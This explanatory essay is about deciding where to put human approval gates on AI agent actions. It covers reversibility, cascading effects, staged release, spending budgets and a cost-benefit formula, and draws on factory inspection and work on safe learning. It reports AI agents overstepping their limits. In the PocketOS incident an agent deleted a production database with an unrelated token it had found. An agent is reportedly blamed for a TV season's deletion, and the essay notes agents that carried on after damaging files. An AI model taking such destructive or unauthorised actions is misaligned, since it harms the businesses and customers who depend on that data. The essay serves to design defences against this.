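Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appear to be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by software that uses Claude through the company's public API. Claude judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible.

The figure has several weaknesses. Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so they relied on Claude's judgement, which they checked against internal data where they could. Some of the calls may have been simulations. Anthropic also couldn't link calls into sessions, so the figure may miss a series of harmless-looking steps that together did something irreversible. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file many times. The share could be much higher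 in a business that sends emails and takes payments all day, and in the subscription company's job it is about 4%.

Waghmare and Sufi's registry gives a far larger percentage, but it counts tools instead of calls. It covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Its draft labels put 333 of them in R0 and 115, or 21.5%, in R4. R4 accounts for more than half of the 203 tools that have an effect. R4's share of tools can be much higher than its share of calls because an agent may use a file-reading tool hundreds of times for every email it sends.

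*Revisable by Design* treats a share of tools as if it were a share of steps. Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They conclude that a run of *n* steps will average at least (1 − ratio) × *n* steps that can't be undone without some loss. The subscription company's job involves eight kinds of step. If the agent has one tool for each, four of the eight are reversible and the ratio is 0.5, so the formula gives at least 50 such steps in a hundred. The actual number is four. The formula would be right if the agent used all its tools equally often, but this agent mostly reads and drafts.

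The count of 115 also depends on the labels, which Waghmare and Sufi drafted with help from AI. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated all but two, which he left out for lack of evidence. Only 75 of the 148 ratings (51%) matched the draft labels, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

| Draft label | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 |
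| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 5 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 |

The review mostly upheld the labels for tools that do nothing and for tools that do something irreversible. Nearly all the disagreement was over the labels in between. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, the review confirmed one and moved five to irreversible.

The review wasn't independent. Sufi, a coauthor, did it alone and approved AI-proposed answers in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. People often approve long lists of requests without checking each one carefully, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, which probably made the overall match look worse than it would across the whole registry.

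The reasons for the disagreement are more useful than the rate. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out a recovery and whether outsiders would see the change. Nobody can answer those questions from a tool's description, but a company can answer many of them for its own systems by finding out who can restore its backups and which changes trigger an email.

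The labels that come with the tools don't reliably show which actions can be undone either. The Model Context Protocol, for example, lets a developer mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes and compared the results with their draft labels for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools. None of the hints can express that an action is compensable, so the translation misclassified every R2 tool in the comparison.

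### Making a step undoable

A company can also change a step so that someone can undo it, in which case it may not need a gate there. Zhai and colleagues argue that only better tools or postponing irreversible steps will reduce the harm from a mistake, because even a more capable model can't unsend an email.

Soft deletion is probably the cheapest change for the subscription company. The delete command marks the old records as deleted and hides them, and the software erases them for good only after, say, 30 days. Until then, an employee can bring them back by removing the mark. The deletion can therefore run without a gate, which leaves three gates in the workflow.

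Keeping deleted records in the trash for 30 days doesn't protect them if the agent can also empty the trash, so the agent should not have permission to do that. It also fails if nobody notices the mistake within the 30 days. If the mailing software ignores the mark that shows a customer's record was deleted, it will keep sending mail to that customer. The company also can't keep everything forever to be safe, because some data must be erased, for example when a customer has a legal right to have it erased.

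Delayed sending does something similar for email. The software holds each message for a few minutes, during which the sender can cancel it. Cancelling undoes the step completely because no outsider has seen the message. But the delay can run out before anyone checks the message. That risk may be acceptable for a reply to one customer, but the company should keep the gate for a message to every customer. Delayed sending is also unsuitable for messages that people are waiting for, such as login codes.

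A saved copy on separate storage covers more kinds of change. Before the agent alters something, the system copies it to a place where the agent can't write. Waghmare and Sufi let such a copy lower a step to R1 only if the company states what it saves, how to restore it and how long it keeps the copy. The system must also confirm before each action that the copy exists. If it can't, the step goes back to its original class. When they simulated a missing copy in the file tests, the system held back the agent's edit every time.

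A backup has to be stored separately because an agent that can delete the original could otherwise delete the backup too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that duplicate drives don't solve this problem, since they protect against drive failure rather than accidental deletion. Even a perfect backup can't undo a disclosure, and restoring one carelessly can overwrite a colleague's later work.

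The copy may also not exist. In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show The Challenge from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff, the production company, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work.

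TV4 disputes that account. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how the channel's statements changed. At first TV4 said it knew nothing about any role for AI. Its programme director then said that no AI agent had acted on its own and that the main problem was the failure of Mastiff's backup. Later the channel said its investigation had found that the loss was due to human error at Mastiff, "not AI." TV4 has kept the details private, so it isn't clear who or what deleted the files.

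The deletion would have done the same damage whether a person or an agent made it, because the backup that should have made it reversible didn't work. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again, but that is expensive compensation and doesn't undo the deletion. Anyone who had labelled deletions on that server restorable because Mastiff had a backup system would have been wrong.

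The subscription company can test its backup in an afternoon. Before it removes the human approval step for deletions, someone should restore last night's copy to a spare machine and check that all the customer records are there.

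## When does a small step spread too far to undo?

A step can be easy to undo and still do lasting harm if its effects multiply faster than people notice and repair them. Suppose the subscription company's agent publishes a yearly plan at $12 instead of $120. An employee can correct the page in a few seconds. But if the low price draws 10 orders a minute and nobody notices for three hours, the mistake has already produced 1,800 orders:

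10 orders a minute × 180 minutes = 1,800 orders

Honouring the 1,800 orders placed at the wrong price would cost the company $108 each, or $194,400. Cancelling them would be cheaper, but it would take one employee 150 hours at five minutes per customer. While the wrong price is still up, 600 new orders arrive every hour and she can cancel only 12.

The order rate may also rise. If buyers share the bargain on a forum and orders double every hour, the three hours bring 600, 1,200 and 2,400 orders, or 4,200 in all. Noticing an hour sooner would prevent more than half of them.

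A cascading effect reaches further systems or people before anyone stops it. A typo in a draft has only a local effect, because it stays in the draft. Engineers often call the extent of the possible damage the blast radius. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security research on agents, describes several ways to measure it. One is to count everything an agent's permissions allow it to touch, whatever its task.

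People don't always notice harm quickly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined public reports of agents mishandling files. Among cases where it was known whether and when users noticed the harm, they noticed immediately in 83%, later in 10% and never in 8%. The real figures are probably worse, since people can't report harm they haven't seen. In cases where the agent's reaction was known, 68% carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

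A step can spread through shared resources, automatic propagation or accumulation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of similar dangers even in companies that already have approval gates.

### Shared resources: the PocketOS deletion

An agent may treat a step as local when the step affects something other systems depend on. This happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane describes a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the company's systems. The agent was Cursor, a coding assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

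The agent hit a mismatch in its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also let its holder delete live data. The agent sent Railway a single request, and nine seconds later the production database, which customers were using, was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept with the volume.

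When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but such a guess would be consistent with what it did.

An approval prompt might not have saved the database. The request that Crane published includes the volume's ID but nothing that marks the data as live. A reviewer who knew that the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent to a person's phone. The provider is also better able to tell the person what the volume contains.

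Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the main events but differs on the token. Crane wrote that all of Railway's tokens carried full permissions. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious, and PocketOS ended up with a token that covered its whole account. Measured by permissions, the token's blast radius was already enormous while it sat unused in a file.

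Reports also differ on how much data was recovered. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane had no answer from Railway about recovery and was working from a three-month-old backup. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. But Abdelwahab says the customer is running again "with all their data", because Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane confirmed the recovery that Sunday and said it took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in. Techzine's version matches Crane's first post, so it probably describes the situation before the recovery. Crane and Railway's version is more likely, because they agree that the data was recovered even though they were in open dispute.

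The recovery came too late for the rental firms. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Nobody could have counted on the recovery beforehand, either. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Only manual deletions in Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour recovery window. Abdelwahab says Railway has since extended that window to the API and now also delays deleting backups.

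Shared resources cause trouble on a smaller scale too. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. One agent trying to fix a single missing file removed the entire set of programs used to build the software.

Developers can make such connections easier to see. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) proposes that every tool declare a footprint, a list of the resources it reads and writes. A tool that updates a calendar event would declare that one event, while a search tool would declare all events. If software can't tell in advance which resource a call will touch, it treats the call as if it could touch any resource of that kind. A designer could use footprints to require human review of any call that writes to something another system reads. However, a footprint can leave out effects the developer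 doesn't know about. If the footprint for Railway's delete command had listed the volume but not its backups, the reviewer would still have been misled about the loss of the backups, which was the worst part.

### Automatic propagation: the CrowdStrike update

Some systems copy a change to many places without anyone's approval. The subscription company's website, phone app and billing software might all read the same price list, so one wrong entry would appear in all three.

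The best-documented example is an ordinary software update. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and regularly receives small files describing new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27. The file made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list of 20, which crashed Windows.

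CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, an average of about 109,000 for each minute it was available. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but didn't help those that kept crashing before they could download the corrected version. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) told customers to restart each machine, preferably with a network cable attached so it would connect faster. If the machine crashed again, somebody had to repair it by hand, and might also need a recovery key if its disk was encrypted. For some cloud servers, the guide told customers to detach the disk, attach it to another server, delete the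 file there and move the disk back.

CrowdStrike reversed the release in 78 minutes, but recovering from its effects took about ten days. The company introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of the affected product's Windows installations were online by 29 July.

A person reviewing the file would probably have approved it. The automatic checker had passed it because of a bug, and four earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the mismatch between 20 and 21 values had been there all along, but stayed hidden because the earlier files accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon never tried to read that value.

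Agents can cause the same kind of damage with one command that names many targets. Anthropic says its classifier stopped Claude from shutting down processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and from making deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Someone who saw only one of those shutdowns might reasonably have thought it was routine.

### Accumulation: small steps that add up

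In the third case, no single step spreads. Suppose the subscription company lets its agent give any unhappy customer a $20 credit without asking. Nobody would want to approve each credit, but if a billing fault brings in 500 complaints overnight, the agent will have given away $10,000 by morning.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives a larger example. A company has fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day, and the agents normally stay well below that because they buy at different times. But one event prompts all of them to buy at once. Every order passes its own check, yet together the orders total about $600,000, 2.4 times the daily limit.

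The paper proposes a shared ledger in which all orders draw on one budget. Each order uses up an amount based on how much the company would still lose after trying to reverse it, and the system refuses any order that would exceed the limit. The ledger can't rely solely on a tool's own declarations, because a compromised tool could split a large order into many small ones or describe it as easier to reverse than it is.

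Read permissions can add up in the same way. Each of an agent's database queries may be harmless, but together the answers can reveal far more than its task requires. *FactGate* (2026) limits an agent's total exposure to data across queries. In a pilot of 36 runs on a table of ten expense records, the agents began by trying to list every row, whether or not the limit was in place. When FactGate refused, they needed one extra step and still answered correctly without seeing the rows they didn't need. With only ten records, the pilot shows little about how often such a limit would interfere with real work.

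A running total gives the company a sensible point at which to involve a person. The agent can hand out credits freely up to, say, $1,000 a day, and then has to wait until an employee allows more. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating coding agents, recommends a warning at 80% of the limit, slowing the agents down at 90% and halting them at 100%. For the credits, that means a warning at $800 and a slowdown at $900.

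A cap also helps when nobody is watching. If the website accepts only 50 orders at a new price until someone confirms the price, the company has at most 50 wrong orders to settle, whether the employee checks after ten minutes or after the weekend. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends several nested limits, from a sandbox around the program to limits on requests and spending. Tighter limits stop more legitimate work, so a shop that expects a rush of customers would need a higher cap.

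### How staged release limits the damage

In a staged release, a company applies a change to a small share of its targets and widens it only if nothing goes wrong. For the new price, it could work like this:

1. The website shows the new price to 1% of visitors. Engineers call this first share a canary.
2. The company waits for an observation period of an hour while software compares these visitors' orders with everyone else's.
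3. If the average order differs by more than 20%, the software restores the old price. The company fixes this stop condition in advance, so that nobody can explain away a bad number later.
4. Otherwise, the new price goes to 10% of visitors, then 50%, then everyone, with another observation period after each step.

If orders are spread evenly among visitors, the wrong price does much less damage:

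| Hour | Visitors who see the price | Wrong orders in that hour | Total so far | Total without stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6 | 6 | 600 |
| 2 | 10% | 60 | 66 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 50% | 300 | 366 | 1,800 |

The stop condition should catch this mistake in the first hour, because six orders at $12 are far below the usual $120. The company would then have six orders to settle instead of 1,800. Even if the check failed and nobody noticed for three hours, it would have 366 orders to settle. The drawback is that a correct change also takes three hours to reach everyone.

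CrowdStrike already released the Falcon program in stages, beginning with its own staff, but it did not do this for the small files because it treated them as configuration data. It now sends those files to successive groups of machines, with time to collect measurements after each group. If the July update had gone first to 1% of the machines it eventually hit, about 85,000 would have crashed, compared with about 850 at 0.01%. Repairing 85,000 machines by hand is still a lot of work, so the first group should be small in number as well as in percentage.

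A smaller first share also provides less evidence. Suppose a fault affects only one order in 100, such as those paid in a foreign currency. The chance that at least one of *n* orders shows it is

1 − 0.99^*n*

The chance is about 6% after the first hour's six orders, just under half after 66 orders, and 97% after 366. The company could keep the first share at 1% for longer, or deliberately include some foreign customers in it.

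A staged release can include a human refusal point, where an employee decides whether to extend it to more people. The software can still stop the release on its own when something looks wrong. The employee can base the decision on real orders from the earlier stage. CrowdStrike's staff had no such early results when they sent the faulty file to everyone.

### Where staged release fails

Staging works only if the harm shows up during the observation period. If the agent enters the wrong renewal date for yearly subscribers, nothing looks odd for months, and by then every customer has the wrong date. A company could observe the first group for a full year, but few changes can wait that long.

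Some harm, such as a leaked password, never shows up in the measurements because it doesn't crash anything or change the average order. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the cases that users never noticed typically involved agents passing credentials to outsiders, and security researchers had to report them. A good record therefore proves little, just as CrowdStrike's four uneventful files proved little about the fifth release.

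The company can't recall a message from customers who received it in the first batch. If the subscription company has 50,000 customers and emails 1% of them first, a wrong email reaches 500 people instead of 50,000. Sending in stages is worth doing, but it doesn't help those 500, so someone still needs to read the message before the first batch goes out.

Other steps can't be tried on a smaller scale. PocketOS could not have deleted 1% of its production volume as a test. Accumulated harm may also appear only at full scale. For example, a company may be able to afford a discount for a hundred customers but not for all of them.

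### Choosing a treatment for each step

Reversibility and reach together suggest four treatments:

| | The effect stays local | The effect cascades |
|---|---|---|
| The company can undo it | No gate, as for editing the copy of the database | Staged release with monitoring, as for switching other software to the corrected copy |
| The company can't undo it | A gate for each item or batch, as for charging cards | A gate with the fullest review, as for emailing all customers or publishing prices |

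The switch in the upper right is an easily overlooked step, in which the company's billing and mailing software starts using the corrected records before the agent deletes the old ones. The company can switch back as long as it keeps the old records, but until it switches back, any mistake in the new ones reaches every system that uses them. The company should therefore move a few customers first and check their records before it charges or emails anyone.

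Card charges are in the lower left because each affects one customer. The employee can approve the ordinary $12 charges as a batch and review unusual amounts one by one. A batch of thousands is closer to the cell on the right, so she might release 50 charges first and see whether customers complain before releasing the rest.

In the lower right, the company should add staging to the gate where it can. A person should check a new price before any visitors see it, and the company can then try it on only some of them.

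A single severity score would hide some of these differences. Anthropic graded harmful actions from 0, for a fully reversible action inside the local workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. The scale is useful for comparing incidents, but a designer can't tell from a score in the middle whether to stage a step or put a gate in front of it.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades attacks on agents, rates office tools separately on reversibility and reach, then combines the two ratings into a level. Deleting a file is irreversible but local, so it gets level 3. Rescheduling a meeting is reversible, but it gets level 4 if outsiders are attending and level 2 if not. The request to reschedule doesn't list the participants, so the software has to look them up to determine the level.

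A designer may also have to look beyond the request to decide where a step belongs in the table. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would not cascade. If nobody can say what else depends on a resource, it is safer to assume that a change to it will cascade.

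## How much is a gate worth at a given step?

A gate is worth the harm we expect it to prevent, minus the cost of running it. Under some plausible assumptions, carefully reviewing the subscription company's card charges is worth about $90 per run, while reviewing one correction to the database copy costs more than it saves.

### The formula

The value of a gate depends on seven quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
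- *d* is the chance that the reviewer refuses a wrong action.
- *H* is the loss if a wrong action runs.
- *R* is the loss if the reviewer refuses it in time, such as the cost of redoing the step.
- *f* is the chance that the reviewer refuses a right action.
- *F* is the cost of that false alarm.
- *c* is the cost of the review itself, mostly the reviewer's time.

Without a gate, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. With one, some wrong actions still run, the reviewer refuses others, and the company pays for the reviews and the false alarms:

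*p* × [(1 − *d*) × *H* + *d* × *R*] + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F* + *c*

Subtracting this from *p* × *H* gives the value of the gate:

V = *p* × *d* × (*H* − *R*) − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F* − *c*

If *V* is positive, the gate saves more than it costs. If the employee can refuse a charge only after the money has moved, *R* equals *H* and the first term is zero, so the company loses the cost of the review.

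### Reviewing a hundred steps or four

Suppose each of the agent's hundred steps has a 1% chance of being wrong. A wrong step caught in time costs $10 to redo, and the employee never refuses a correct one. A wrong step that gets past her costs the company $50 if it is one of the 96 reversible steps and $20,000 if it is one of the four irreversible ones.

She reviews quickly, at a cost of $2 per step, and catches one wrong action in ten. That is between the 17% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused early in a session and the 5% they refused late. The value of each gate is then:

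- at an ordinary step, 0.01 × 0.10 × $40 − $2 = −$1.96
- at an irreversible step, 0.01 × 0.10 × $19,990 − $2 = $17.99

Reviewing all hundred steps loses the company about $116 per run compared with reviewing nothing. Reviewing only the four steps gains it about $72. If she spends longer on those four, so that each review costs $10 and catches half of the wrong actions, the gain rises to about $360.

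| What the employee reviews | Wrong actions she refuses | Cost of her time | Value per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hundred steps, quickly | 10% | $200 | −$116 |
| The four irreversible steps, quickly | 10% | $8 | $72 |
| All hundred steps, carefully | 50% | $1,000 | −$581 |
| The four irreversible steps, carefully | 50% | $40 | $360 |

If there are no false alarms, a gate breaks even when the loss it guards against is

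*H* = *R* + *c* / (*p* × *d*)

The break-even point for the quick review is $10 + $2 / 0.001, or $2,010. The careful review has the same break-even point because it costs five times as much and catches five times as many mistakes. Its net gain above that point, or net loss below it, is five times that of the quick review.

### How much the assumptions matter

Nobody knows an agent's error rate exactly, and a reviewer's attention is even harder to measure, so the next table varies both while keeping the cost of each review at $2.

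| Chance the action is wrong | Chance she refuses a wrong one | Break-even loss | Value of four gates | Value of a hundred gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | $20,010 | $0 | −$192 |
| 1% | 5% | $4,010 | $32 | −$158 |
| 1% | 10% | $2,010 | $72 | −$116 |
| 1% | 50% | $410 | $392 | $219 |
| 5% | 50% | $90 | $1,991 | $1,895 |

In the last two rows, reviewing everything is better than reviewing nothing, but using four gates is better still. A company that compared only the first two options would conclude that uniform review works. Gates on the ordinary steps are worth adding only when *p* × *d* is above 5%, for example if the agent gets more than one step in ten wrong and the employee catches half of the mistakes.

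The company therefore needs only rough estimates. In the original example, *p* × *d* would have to be ten times smaller before the four gates were no longer worth adding, and fifty times larger before the other 96 were.

False alarms make uniform review look worse. Hossain and colleagues tested volunteers who refused 8% to 14% of safe requests. If the employee refuses 10% of the right actions and each refusal wastes $20, every gate costs another $1.98. The four careful gates are still worth $352, but the hundred quick ones now lose $314. A false alarm can also cost much more than $20, for instance if she holds back a renewal notice that legally has to go out that day.

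The formula treats each gate separately, although they all draw on the same person's attention. If 96 extra requests reduced her chance of catching a wrong irreversible action from 50% to 10%, the company would lose another $320 per run:

4 × 0.01 × 0.40 × $19,990 ≈ $320

That is more than the $192 the extra quick reviews cost in time. A shorter list may not improve her attention that much, since Yan's participants did no better with 10 requests than with 18.

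The formula also averages losses over many runs. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $20,000 should enter a much larger figure for *H*, because it can't make up the loss on later runs.

### How reversibility and reach change the loss

Irreversibility and reach don't need separate terms because both change *H*. If the company can restore what a wrong step damaged, *H* is little more than the cost of restoring it. If the effect spreads, *H* grows with the number of people or systems it reaches.

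Take the deletion of the old records. Suppose a mistaken deletion costs $50 with a working backup and $20,000 without one. If the backup works 95% of the time, the average loss is

0.95 × $50 + 0.05 × $20,000 ≈ $1,048

This is below the break-even loss of $2,010, so the company can drop the gate. If the backup works only 85% of the time, the average loss is about $3,043 and the gate is worth keeping. The gate breaks even when the backup works roughly 90% of the time.

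Staged release has a similar effect on the wrong yearly price. If a stop condition halts the release after six orders, the loss falls from $194,400 to $648, and checking the price by hand no longer seems worthwhile. But if the stop condition fails one time in ten, and 366 orders go through when it does, the average loss is about $4,536, which is enough to justify a gate as well.

### Inspection in factories

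Factories face the same problem when they decide where to inspect a product that passes through a series of machines, any of which can spoil it. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies in discrete-part manufacturing* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) describes the trade-off. Inspecting only finished products is cheap, but the factory then scraps expensive goods. Inspecting earlier costs more, but may let the factory scrap a spoiled product before it has spent much on it.

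*When to Inspect!*, a short note that applies factory rules to the analysis of test results, lists some rules of thumb from a 1994 review by K. Tang and J. Tang. They fit the formula well:

- Inspect after procedures that are likely to produce faulty items, because *p* is high.
- Inspect before costly procedures, because the factory would waste them on a faulty item.
- Inspect before procedures where faulty items may jam machines, because the damage would spread.
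- Inspect before procedures that cover up faults, because an inspector would struggle to find them afterwards.

Trippi's *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (1968) gives an example of the last rule. A factory may be able to test for a fault easily until it adds the outer casing, and not at all after that. Trippi also describes an irreversible operation, in which a machine removes material from a part. If the machine removes too little, the factory can often rework the part, but if it removes too much, the part may be scrap.

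Deleting the old customer records is irreversible. It also makes mistakes in the corrected records harder to find, because nobody can compare those records with the originals afterward. The employee should make that comparison before she approves the deletion.

Rules of thumb can mislead, though. Peters and Williams (1984) tested five of them in *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*. For several, the condition that was supposed to make the rule work was not associated with how well the rule performed. Estimating the quantities is safer than relying on a rule just because it sounds sensible.

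Inspecting a fixed share of items is also a poor compromise in the simplest models. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, showed that inspection and scrap costs are lowest when the factory inspects either every item or none at each possible inspection point. White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, found the same under certain conditions for factories that replace faulty items with good ones.

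This is because costs and savings in such models rise in proportion to the number of items inspected. Each inspection saves or loses the same amount, so the factory should inspect the whole batch if inspecting one item saves money, and none of it if inspecting one item loses money. By the same reasoning, the subscription company gains nothing by reviewing a random half of its identical $12 charges.

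However, Lindsay and Bishop assumed an inspector who makes no mistakes. A reviewer who tires is less likely to catch a mistake in the hundredth item than in the first, so it can be best to stop inspecting partway, as in Turan's model. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, allowed for inspectors' mistakes. The best policy usually still had one range of conditions in which to inspect and another in which not to, but they found exceptions.

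Finding the best set of inspection points can take a lot of computing, because *n* possible points allow 2^*n* plans. Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011), in *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, compared all 1,024 plans for a line of ten workstations. A shortcut limited to 252 of those plans produced one that cost about 3% more than the best. Trippi found that moving inspection points away from their best positions changed the total cost relatively little.

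Mistakes may matter more in an agent's workflow. In the example, leaving out a gate at an irreversible step gives up about $90 per run, while an unnecessary quick review wastes only about $2. A designer who is unsure about a step should therefore usually add the gate, unless doing so at many steps would make the reviewer stop paying attention.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can be valuable even when acting now looks profitable. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area that could not be restored later. If people will learn more about the costs and benefits later, leaving the area alone has an extra value, which economists call option value, because it keeps both choices open. Henry (1974) found a similar effect in investment decisions, where someone who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages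 will choose the irreversible option too often.

Suppose deleting the old records would save $500 in storage costs, and there is a 1% chance that the new records are so faulty that losing the old ones would cost $20,000. Deleting them today is worth $300 on average:

$500 − 0.01 × $20,000 = $300

Next week's billing run will show whether the new records are sound. Keeping the old ones until then costs $20, and the company can still delete them if all is well:

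0.99 × $500 − $20 = $475

Waiting is worth $175 more than deleting today, even though deleting today has a positive expected value. The gate formula gives the same answer if *d* is 1, *R* is the $500 saving the company gives up by keeping the records, and *c* is the $20.

The case for waiting depends on two of the assumptions. If the company could restore the records for $50, deleting them today would be worth $499.50, so the company shouldn't wait. And if the billing run revealed nothing about the new records, the company would pay $20 for a delay and then face the same decision. Likewise, a gate only delays a step if the employee receives a request at noon and approves it at two without looking at anything new.

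Refusing can also close off choices. If a login code arrives an hour late, the customer may already have given up, so the argument for waiting is strongest when the action would work just as well tomorrow.

### Asking a mentor when mistakes are irreparable

So far the company has known which steps could do serious harm. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may not know this, and it can't safely find out by trying. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how often such an agent would need help in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

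In this model, the agent acts over *T* rounds. In each round it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances in each round, so small risks add up quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

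The agent never sees these chances and learns only from the mentor. The goal is for its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor falls towards zero.

Plaut and colleagues also assume what they call local generalization, which means that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with any loss of safety at most proportional to the difference between the two. Without an assumption of this kind, the mentor's answer in one situation couldn't be used to judge what is safe in another.

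Even with it, their first theorem is negative. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls to zero, then in the worst case the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's approaches 1:

mentor's chance − agent's chance → 1 as *T* → ∞

The agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action. The mentor's answer in one region doesn't help the agent in any other. The agent asks too rarely to cover all the regions, so it guesses in most of them and is often wrong. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the agent makes so many that a catastrophe is nearly certain.

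The second theorem shows that one algorithm can achieve both goals if the mentor's behaviour comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. In one version of the theorem, the class must have finite VC dimension, which limits how many situations its policies can answer in every possible combination, and the situations can't be concentrated too heavily in a small region. In the other, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter limit that works even if an opponent chooses the situations. In both versions, the algorithm mostly follows a policy that it learns from the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor at random intervals and whenever a situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take.

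The subscription company's agent could learn the rule "refund any customer who paid more than the listed price" from examples. If the right refund depended on some unrelated fact about each customer, the agent would have to keep asking.

The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the limit on how many times the agent asks in *T* rounds grows roughly as *T*^((4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 questions in a million rounds when *n* is 1, but about 720,000 when *n* is 10. These are upper limits, so an agent might need far fewer. But an agent could ask in most rounds for years and still meet the guarantee that the share of rounds in which it asks falls to zero.

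A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), extends the result to agents that also have useful work to do. It shows that, under similar assumptions, an agent can approach the mentor's average performance while asking for help less and less often, even if some of its actions permanently change what it can do next.

Both papers measure the agent against its mentor, so the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. The mentor in the model also never gets tired, and it demonstrates the right action, which is harder than clicking "approve" on the agent's proposal. But the results support asking for review when a situation is new to the agent, as well as when the possible loss is large. If the agent has never handled a payment in a foreign currency, its chance of making a mistake is probably well above 1%.

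### Mistakes that pile up in reversible work

Gating only the irreversible steps seems insufficient, because an early error can waste time even when every step can be undone. If the agent misreads the price list at step 5 and nobody checks until step 96, it may have to redo 92 steps.

For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When they found a mistake, most checked the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

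The researchers turned this into a model that chooses when to ask. Once the agent makes a mistake, the model treats everything after it as wrong. For each possible next check, it adds up the expected time:

time to check + P(no mistake) × time for the rest + Σ P(first mistake at step *m*) × (time to find it, correct it and redo the work, plus time for the rest)

The sum covers every step since the last check. The model starts at the end of the task and works backwards to find the schedule with the shortest expected time. Trippi's inspection plan has much the same structure, with each inspection's cost depending on where the last one was.

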